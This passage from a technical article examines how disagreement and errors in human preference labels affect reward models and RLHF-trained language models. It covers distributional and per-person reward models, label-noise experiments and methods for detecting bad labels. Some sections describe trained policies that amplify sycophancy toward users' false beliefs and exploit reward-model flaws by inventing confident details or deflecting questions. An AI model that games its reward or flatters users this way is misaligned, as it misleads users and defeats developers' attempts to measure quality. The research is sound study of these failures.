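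final odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes it give the longer answer 98% of the time. The 40% who prefer short answers will almost never get one unless they ask for it.

In practice, reward models often fail to show how divided annotators are. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. When annotators had significant preferences for opposite answers, the average gap was 1.34, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. They report the same pattern for Bradley-Terry models, even those trained on every label. Some gap is reasonable,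 since a diverging pair may have three annotators on one side and one on the other.

Language models that judge answers also fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. One picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators' preferences diverged and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed.

### When the majority's favourite loses

Pooling everyone's labels can even reverse a majority preference. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", their term for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave the label. Assuming unlimited labels spread evenly over all the pairs, they prove the Borda count result described earlier, so the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest score.

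Suppose ten people compare three wedding speeches. The values below come from an example in the paper's proof:

| Speech | Value to six people | Value to three people | Value to one person | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: daring jokes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| B: mild jokes | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| C: plain toast | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

A beats both B and C by six votes to four, and B beats C by nine to one. A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%. B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B and A's average value is more than twice B's. B's fitted score is about 0.15 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that A would win only 46% of comparisons with B.

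Without C in the data, A would score highest. A developer can therefore change the winner by including an answer that hardly anyone likes best.

A majority vote on each pair would put A first here, but it doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Leaving out the grants saves the majority a little time, but poorer students might not learn how they could afford college.

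More labels wouldn't solve this problem. If half the annotators choose each answer, the labels are the same whether one half cares slightly or intensely. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone. Pooled training does rank answers by average value in some cases, such as when people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer.

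### Reward models that predict a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how people's scores for an answer vary, as well as the average. The main version from Zhang and colleagues works in four steps:

1. For each answer, predict a mean score and a standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean.
2. Combine these into a range of likely differences between answers A and B.
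3. Turn the differences into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
4. Adjust the model until the predicted share of each label is close to the share that annotators gave.

Suppose responses A and B have the same mean score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.25, the model predicts that 95% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call it a tie, and 23% will significantly prefer each response. An ordinary reward model would score A and B equally in both cases.

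Zhang and colleagues tested how well different models could identify diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more likely to be diverging than a random pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement.

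| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 | Choices predicted correctly, MultiPref | Choices predicted correctly, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Share of annotators giving each rating from 1 to 5 | Not tested | 0.648 | Not tested | 65.9% |

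The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with no loss of accuracy on MultiPref. But an AUROC of 0.615 means that, given one pair on which annotators disagreed and one on which they agreed, the model still ranks them in the wrong order 38% of the time. A developer who removed every pair it flagged would therefore also lose many on which annotators agreed.

Simple choices between A and B aren't enough to determine both the means and the standard deviations. For example, doubling all of them leaves every predicted choice unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough quality labels to determine them. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the fixed boundaries for ties and slight preferences help with the same problem.

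Once a model detects disagreement, a developer also has to decide what to do about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule that compares answers by the low end of each one's range of predicted scores. They tested it on Anthropic's data, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Before the test, they used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which standard applied.

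An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 13% for a distributional model using the cautious rule. The distributional model was slightly less accurate on ordinary helpfulness questions, at 66% compared with 68%. Applying the same caution to the wedding example would favour the plain toast, because its lowest value is 2, compared with 1 for the mild jokes and 0 for the daring ones.

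### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach looks for groups of annotators with similar preferences and trains the policy to serve whichever group is doing worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their labels.
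3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and repeat the assignment until the groups stop changing.
4. Find the group with the lowest average score under the current policy.
5. Update the policy to raise that group's score, then check again which group is lowest.

In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. With equal numbers in each group, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was twice as large, this fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group stayed at about 72% at both ratios.

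GPT-4 again acted as the judge, this time comparing the trained policies with the starting model. In the experiment with the same two groups, the policy that protected the worst-off group won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on the two groups' labels, pooled at a ratio of ten to one, won 55% and 45% respectively.

In these tests, the method sorted every simulated annotator into the correct group within four rounds. Real people are unlikely to divide so neatly. A person might prefer short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, and so belong to different groups for different questions.

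Finding the worst-off group also requires a common scale for all groups' scores. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so raising all of one group's scores equally changes no predicted choice, but it could mean that group no longer has the lowest score. The labels can't settle how to compare one group's satisfaction with another's, so the developer has to decide. And if a few trolls form their own group, training may focus on pleasing them. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

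### A reward model for each person

Per-person reward models predict what each individual would choose. Few people provide enough labels to train a separate model, so the methods surveyed in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) share most of the model among all users and estimate only a small part for each user.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a set of shared scores, V₁ to V_K, and gives each person a set of weights:

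person's score for an answer = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_KV_K

The weights can't be negative and they add up to 1. Training adjusts the shared scores and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the earlier example of blunt and gentle comments on a poem, suppose one shared score rewards frankness, giving the blunt comment 3 and the gentle one 0, while another rewards kindness and reverses those scores. A person with weights of 0.8 for frankness and 0.2 for kindness would score the blunt comment 2.4 and the gentle one 0.6, and so would choose the blunt one 86% of the time. With the weights reversed, the person would choose the gentle one just as often. The developer needs only enough of a new user's choices to estimate that user's weights.

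This requires knowing which labels came from the same person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) notes that one earlier method needs annotators' identities during training, which rules out anonymous data. Shared or rented accounts, like those on Outlier, would also mix several people's preferences.

Predicting personal preferences is still difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs, and reports that current models do poorly. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers. These models were shared across users and predicted general ratings, so the result shows the weakness of using one model for everyone more than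 any failure of per-person models.

### Objections to preserving every disagreement

Some dissenting labels are mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* criticises keeping every label, since labelling data always contains some error. If two people count how often a name appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. Differences over what counts as sexist language, however, may reflect experience and belief. A distributional model can treat careless clicks as a difference in taste, and a method that sorts annotators into groups might give careless annotators a group of their own.

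But stricter rules can produce agreement on the wrong thing. The same paper describes researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their annotators agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A deployed model must also give some answer, however well its developer understands the disagreement. Sometimes one answer can serve everybody, such as one that gives both 1957 and 1963 and explains the difference. If a request is unclear, the model can ask what the user meant. Users can also set how long they want responses to be. Refusals leave less room for compromise, because a company has to decide whether its model will help with a given request.

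The way developers test models may discourage some of these solutions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate replies to unclear prompts, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification.

Personalisation avoids many of these compromises, but it can reinforce a user's mistakes. Someone who believes cooked rice keeps for a week may consistently choose answers that say so. In pooled data, better-informed annotators could outvote them, but a personal reward model would learn to score the false answer higher. Developers could reduce this risk by personalising length, format and tone while holding factual claims to a common standard. How to handle the psychiatrists' disagreement is less clear, because reminding a suicidal user that they are talking to an AI affects both the answer's tone and its safety.

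## How label errors pass into the trained model

Label errors reach a trained model in two steps. The reward model fits the faulty labels, which can narrow the score gap between two answers or reverse it. The policy then learns to write whatever scores highest, and this second step makes some errors much worse while others have almost no effect.

### Errors on a single pair

Take a pair on which 90% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap equals the log-odds, which is the logarithm of A's share divided by B's. Here that is the logarithm of 90/10, or 2.20. With plenty of labels, different errors have these effects:

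| Errors in the labels | Labels for A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% are coin flips | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% are reversed | 74% | 1.05 |
| Everyone gives B an extra point | 77% | 1.20 |
| Everyone gives B three extra points | 31% | −0.80 |

If annotators reverse a share η of the labels at random, then:

share for A = 0.5 + (1 − 2η) × (true share − 0.5)

Random errors therefore pull the share towards 50%, but B can't overtake A unless annotators reverse more than half the labels. As in the rice example, choosing labels by coin flip shifts the share half as much as reversing them.

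*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gap narrows because a label has more influence when it contradicts the reward model. If the reward model already scores A 3 points above B, a label for A widens the gap with a force of 0.05, while a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.95, so one mistaken label for B cancels about 20 correct labels for A. The gap stops changing when the total force from labels for A equals the total force from labels for B.

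Random errors also make each label less informative. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove for a simplified model that, if a fraction η of labels is reversed, a method designed to correct for this needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels as it would if none were. That is 2.8 times as many if 20% are reversed and 25 times as many if 40% are.

A bias that all annotators share adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. One extra point for B leaves A ahead on this pair, but it would put B ahead on any pair where A's true lead was less than one point, and collecting more labels would not correct the error.

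Random errors can also reverse the ranking of two answers if they affect some comparisons more than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes such uneven errors as typical of preference data, because annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose three answers to the same question have true scores of 1 for A, 0.8 for C and 0 for B. A is dense and technical, so 40% of the annotators who compare it with B give up and click at random. C is easy to read, and nobody clicks at random when comparing it with B, so C can end up ranked above A.

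| Comparison | True gap | Labels for the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.00 | 64% | 0.57 |
| C and B | 0.80 | 69% | 0.80 |

The reward model now scores C above A, although A is better. More labels on the same two pairs would not help, but comparing A directly with C would. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, A would score highest even if 40% of the labels comparing it with C were also random. But many datasets have only two answers per prompt, so a reward model might learn to undervalue whatever is hard to judge.

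### Experiments with deliberately reversed labels

Several teams have corrupted labels on purpose and measured how much worse the trained policy became. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier replaced the annotators, so the researchers knew the correct label for each of the 10,000 training pairs. They then reversed 40% of the labels at random.

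With clean labels, the reviews had an average sentiment score of 0.99. With the reversed labels, the average was 0.88 after DPO and 0.78 after training with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. The individual scores varied widely, which suggests that most reviews were still very positive but some were clearly negative. The clearly negative share was roughly one in eight after DPO and one in five after reinforcement learning. The task was unusually easy because the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores.

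Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used DPO to train T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters. It learned to summarise Reddit posts and to reply in conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels and later judged the results. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels in three ways:

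- They reversed labels at random.
- They made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality.
- They added a random amount to each answer's score before comparing the scores.

The trained model's win rate measured the share of prompts on which its answer beat the starting model's. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, an extra ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it worse with 50%.

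All three ways of adding errors did similar damage, and Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the number of errors matters more than their type. The second and third ways imitate human mistakes fairly realistically, since people struggle with close pairs. But none of the three makes the errors favour a feature such as length or flattery, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shared biases.

The paper also estimates that 20% to 40% of preference pairs used in training are noisy, a figure that Wang, Liu and colleagues repeat. The paper counts any disagreement with a reference preference, such as an expert's, as noise, so some of the noisy labels may reflect a difference in taste rather than a mistake.

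Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a more recent test with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. They reversed 20% or 40% of the labels at random in two human-labelled datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and the Reddit summaries. They then trained policies with DPO. In a separate test, the starting model wrote 20 answers and a reward model picked the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. GPT-5 compared the results with the starting model's ordinary answers:

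| Method, model and data | Win rate with no added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Llama, conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| DPO, Llama, summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| DPO, Qwen, conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO, Qwen, summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |
| Best of 20, Llama, conversations | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Best of 20, Llama, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
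| Best of 20, Qwen, conversations | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Best of 20, Qwen, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

Reversing 40% of the labels lowered DPO's score by 16 to 19 points. In one case, using the reward model to choose among 20 answers gave worse results than taking the starting model's ordinary answer. The original labels contained errors, so the true error rates were probably higher than the column headings show. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, for example, reversing 20% at random would raise the total to 35%, and reversing 40% would raise it to 45%.

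The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained a small reward model on Anthropic's conversation data after reversing 30% of the labels. When the reversed pairs were those with the largest score gaps, the model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the original labels on 23% of test pairs. The figure rose to 40% when they were the pairs with the smallest gaps, nearly as high as the 44% from reversing half of all labels at random.

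This seems to contradict Gao, Alon and Metzler's finding that errors on close pairs are no worse than other errors. But in their simulation, the better answer still won most close comparisons. Wu reversed every label in the closest group, which is more like a shared bias that decides every close comparison.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a direct test of a bias, in which the researchers reversed labels according to length, so that shorter answers appeared to be better, and trained Pythia-2.8B on the result. When they reversed 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO, a method designed to tolerate wrong labels, predicted test labels less accurately than ordinary DPO. Wang, Liu and colleagues had added random errors instead, and in their study Dr.DPO beat ordinary DPO by an average of more than ten points in win rate. Prediction accuracy and win rate are different measures, but the contrast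 is a reason not to assume that a method tested on random errors will cope with systematic ones.

### How the policy magnifies a shared bias

The earlier formula for a fully trained policy explains why systematic errors are more dangerous:

final odds = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Careful annotators would prefer the correction by one point. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1, the results are:

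| Errors in the labels | Labels for agreeing | Trained policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | Almost never |
| 40% are coin flips | 36% | Less than 0.1% of the time |
| Shared bias of 0.8 points towards agreeing | 45% | 3% of the time |
| Shared bias of 1.2 points towards agreeing | 55% | 65% of the time |
| Shared bias of 1.5 points towards agreeing | 62% | 97% of the time |

The random clicks make no practical difference because the correction still scores higher. The shared bias also does little harm until it exceeds the true gap, after which a small increase can greatly change the policy.

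In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that a small amount of training makes a model agree with a false belief more often if answers that agree with it score higher on average than answers that correct it. With more training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can be enough to cause the increase. The effect is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, because training then has hardly any agreeing answers to reinforce.

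The proof depends on the average of the log-odds, so annotators can prefer agreement on most pairs without creating this problem. If agreement gets 55% of the labels in each of nine comparisons but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Under best-of-n selection, choosing from more answers made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others.

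So the scores predict which way the policy will move, and on most questions they favoured the truth. Some scores favoured agreement instead, but the researchers can't tell whether this came from annotators' bias or the reward models' own mistakes, because they did not examine the labels used to train the reward models.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model makes mistakes even if every label is correct, because it has to score answers unlike those in its training data. Training a policy too hard against it can therefore raise the policy's scores while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

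In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the true standard and called the gold model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs without errors, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then trained a policy against each proxy and checked the policy's answers with the gold model.

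At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, and a and b depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the brackets. Larger proxies and more labels gave better results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The researchers found no equally simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines that question again.

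Gao, Schulman and Hilton also worked out what happens if a proxy's score is the true quality plus an independent random error. If both follow a bell curve and start with an average of zero, then:

expected quality = proxy score × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

V is the variance, or how much something varies. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. The decline in the experiment must have another cause, such as rare but very large errors, or errors that depend on what the answers contain. A policy can exploit errors that depend on content repeatedly. For example, if a proxy overrates lists of sources, the policy can add one to every answer.

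DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of models trained with DPO and similar methods. Win rates still declined after correcting for length.

In newer experiments, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained Qwen and Llama policies of between 1 and 2 billion parameters against proxies, and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy's score had no matching gain in the gold score. Early in one run, the figure was 7%.

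They attribute the levelling off to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had left this penalty out of most of their runs, and found that including it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Training did not increase every flaw that the proxies failed to penalise. Both proxies gave similar scores to answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion and answers that resisted it, although the gold standard scored the first group clearly lower. The trained policies adopted such suggestions about as often as before training. Training reinforces a change in behaviour only if it raises the score, so a policy tends to exploit what a reward model overrates more than what it merely fails to penalise.

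### What held-out accuracy misses

Developers usually test a reward model on labelled pairs held out of its training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs on which it gives the annotator's choice the higher score. But if the same annotators labelled both the training and test pairs, learning their biases raises the model's measured accuracy.

Suppose that in 10% of test pairs one answer is longer but worse, and annotators choose it 73% of the time. On the other pairs they choose the better answer 73% of the time. A reward model that has learned their bias matches 73% of the labels, while one that always prefers the better answer matches only 68%, so a developer who compared the two by their accuracy on these labels would pick the biased model.

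Accuracy can also hide the effect of random errors. Wu found that reversing 10% of the training labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. With 30% reversed, accuracy was still above 61%, but the model's choice changed on 20% of the test pairs. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, which partly offset the new errors in the accuracy figure.

The average score gap was more sensitive. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved it for this model, which had 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it for one with 2 billion. The arithmetic for a single pair puts the halving point between these values, from 19% for a pair with a 90% preference rate to nearly 25% for a very close pair. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so random errors may leave a reward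 model more dependent on superficial features.

Wu then used reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the training labels were reversed, the chosen answers scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model's own scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. These scores would rise for any model that selects the answer it scores highest.

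Benchmarks with more clear-cut pairs can reveal heavy damage. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making half the training labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. But a benchmark score is only a rough guide to how good the resulting policy will be. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces a harder successor to RewardBench and reports that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it produced similarly good policies. Policies were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or was trained on a different set of prompts, and the benchmark score reflects neither problem.

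Part of the difficulty is that the held-out answers come from models that existed before training. Training moves the policy towards answers with unusually high scores, and the test may contain few of these. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises comparing average proxy and gold scores, because the average can hide large errors among the highest-scoring answers.

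Wang, Du and colleagues provide a striking example. They gave a Qwen proxy less training data than a Llama proxy so that both had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%. After training policies against each one, they asked factual questions and also questions about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist:

| Policy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
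|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen trained with the Qwen proxy | 10% | 97% |
| Llama trained with the Qwen proxy | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen trained with the Llama proxy | 67% | 17% |
| Llama trained with the Llama proxy | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident details, and the policies trained with it made up such details. The Llama proxy rewarded signs of diligence, and its policies often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The gold models supplied the labels for both proxies, so human annotators did not directly cause this difference. But a developer who compared the two proxies by held-out accuracy would have had no warning of either problem.

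## Finding and correcting bad labels

Developers can look for bad labels while annotators are working, after the labels come in, or during model training. Most methods compare a label with a known answer, with the same person's earlier choice, or with other people's labels, so errors that everyone shares are the hardest to find.

### Checks during collection

Test questions are pairs with a known better answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. They soon catch people who click at random. If annotators must get at least eight out of ten right, a random clicker passes about 5% of the time, and someone who is right on 95% of easy pairs passes about 99% of the time. But nobody should dispute which answer to a test question is better, so the worse one usually has an obvious flaw. The satisficing annotator described earlier, who read only answer A, got every pair of this kind right and would pass.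 A saboteur can pass by answering the obvious pairs honestly, and someone who copies a chatbot will probably pass too. To catch a shared bias, the developer has to write questions that target it, for example by making the worse answer longer to detect a preference for length. Honest people sometimes fail as well, and *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which they missed attention checks for innocent reasons.

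A developer can find inconsistent annotators by showing them the same pair twice. The developer should swap the order of the two responses the second time, because otherwise someone who always clicks the first one looks perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest rewording items to find preferences that depend on the phrasing. A biased annotator can pass all of these checks, and so can someone with their own definition of "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for differing definitions by comparing groups statistically or asking annotators how they interpret the word.

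Timing checks catch choices made too fast for anyone to have read the answers, but they miss bias, sabotage and careless work done slowly. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining timing and annotators' past acceptance rates with statistics on the labels, though they did not test the combination.

A second reviewer helps most if they label the pair without seeing the original label. Suppose two people are each right on 80% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 32% of pairs, which the developer can send to a third person, and both are wrong on only 4%. If the reviewer instead sees the original label and accepts half of all labels without checking, they leave a wrong label in place on 12% of pairs. In both arrangements, a biased label goes uncorrected if the reviewer has the same bias as the annotator.

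Written explanations can show whether an annotator who disagreed with the others misread an answer or wanted something different from it. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes an earlier project that used annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreements. Annotators in that project judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is a narrower question than which of two answers is better. Explanations also take time to write, and annotators can use a chatbot to write them.

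With a tie button, annotators don't have to invent a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the pattern of answers changed dramatically once people could say they didn't know. But lazy annotators can also press the tie button, and a tie doesn't show whether both answers were good, both were bad or the annotator couldn't tell. The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so the developer has to drop the pair or count it as half a win for each answer.

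### Estimating reliability without known answers

After collection, a developer can estimate the true labels and the annotators' error rates together, without knowing either in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with errors in patient records, but their method works for any label that several people have given to the same items. Documentation from the data-labelling company Toloka describes the method as alternating between estimating the true labels from the annotators' error rates and estimating the error rates from the true labels.

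Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 preference pairs:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 |
| Ana | 11 |
| Ben | 21 |
| Cleo | 21 |

To keep the arithmetic short, assume that A and B are equally often the better answer and that each person makes mistakes equally often in both cases. One round then works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional truth. Ana is in the majority on 89 pairs and Ben and Cleo on 79 each, so their estimated accuracies are 89%, 79% and 79%.
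2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each label. On one pair, Ana chose A and the others chose B. If A is better, the chance of these three choices is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. If B is better, it is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.
3. Recalculate everyone's accuracy, using these probabilities in place of the majority vote. Ana's is now 88%, and Ben's and Cleo's are 75%.

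A second round raises the probability that Ana was right on this pair to 46%, and a third raises it to just over 50%. If the rounds continue, the procedure, which Dawid and Skene describe as slow but sure, settles on a probability of 78%, with estimated accuracies of 95% for Ana and 70% for each of the other two annotators. At those accuracies, Ana's label outweighs the other two combined.

The method can also use a saboteur's labels. If someone is right on only 10% of pairs, their vote for A is strong evidence for B. This works only while honest annotators set the consensus. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lie, which strategyproof aggregation aims to do. The method needs several people to label the same pairs, which multiplies the cost.

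### Giving some choices less weight

Dawid and Skene's method gives an annotator the same error rate on easy and hard pairs. A rationality parameter, ρ, allows mistakes to become rarer as the gap between the answers grows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(ρ × (r_A − r_B))

People choose at random when ρ = 0 and almost always pick the higher-scoring answer when ρ is very high. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula sets ρ to 1 for everyone, so when two scores differ by 1, people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. At ρ = 0.5, they pick it 62% of the time.

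Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, fitted a separate rationality level, ρ, for each type of feedback. In their simulations, people guided a robot across a grid of coloured squares by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes or stopping the robot. The researchers first estimated ρ from feedback on goals they already knew. When people made many mistakes, the fitted values worked much better than the usual value of 1.

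Overestimating ρ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A's true score is 2 points higher than B's, but an annotator chooses B. If ρ is 1, the true scores imply a 12% chance of this choice, so it could easily be a mistake. If ρ is 3, they imply a chance of only 0.2%, and training will change the scores a lot to make the mistaken choice more probable.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated biased people. Fitting ρ helped when these people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen next. In a test with seven real users, fitting ρ improved learning from routes they demonstrated with awkward controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which the users answered almost perfectly.

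A developer may want a separate ρ for each annotator but have no known goals to calibrate with. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) estimates each annotator's rationality, ρ, together with the scores. The method can recover only the ratios between annotators' ρ values, because doubling every ρ and halving every gap between scores changes no prediction. For example, if one annotator chooses A over B 88% of the time and another 73%, the first annotator's ρ is twice the second's. The method assumes that all annotators share the same underlying scores, so a careful annotator with unusual taste will look irrational, and a bias that everyone has will become part of the scores.

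A single annotator can also be rational on one pair and biased on the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to set ρ for every comparison:

ρ = σ(k × (θ − D))

D is the language model's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply ρ falls as D passes θ. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, for example, a D of 0.1 gives a ρ of 0.98 and a D of 0.9 gives 0.02.

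Their example is a classic puzzle about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who makes this mistake gets a low ρ, while someone who avoids it keeps a high one. A method that gave less weight to every label on a tricky question would also discount the correct answers.

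Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 multiple-choice items covering 29 biases, with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained in the ordinary way gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, while one trained with a separate ρ for each comparison gave it 67.6% of the time. Before any training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

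The result depends heavily on the language model that estimates D. For the 21 biases that the model identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training. For the four on which its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed 20 examples with known answers for each bias, because the language model's judgements on some biases had to be reversed. The main comparisons were with a fixed or random ρ, so they don't show how much the simulated human labels added to the language model's own judgements. Every item also had a correct answer, unlike a choice between a blunt and a gentle reply.

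### Correcting the training loss

During training, a developer can account for wrong labels without identifying them. Let L(recorded) be the usual loss for the label in the data, L(reversed) the loss for the opposite label, and ε the share of labels that are wrong.

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful:

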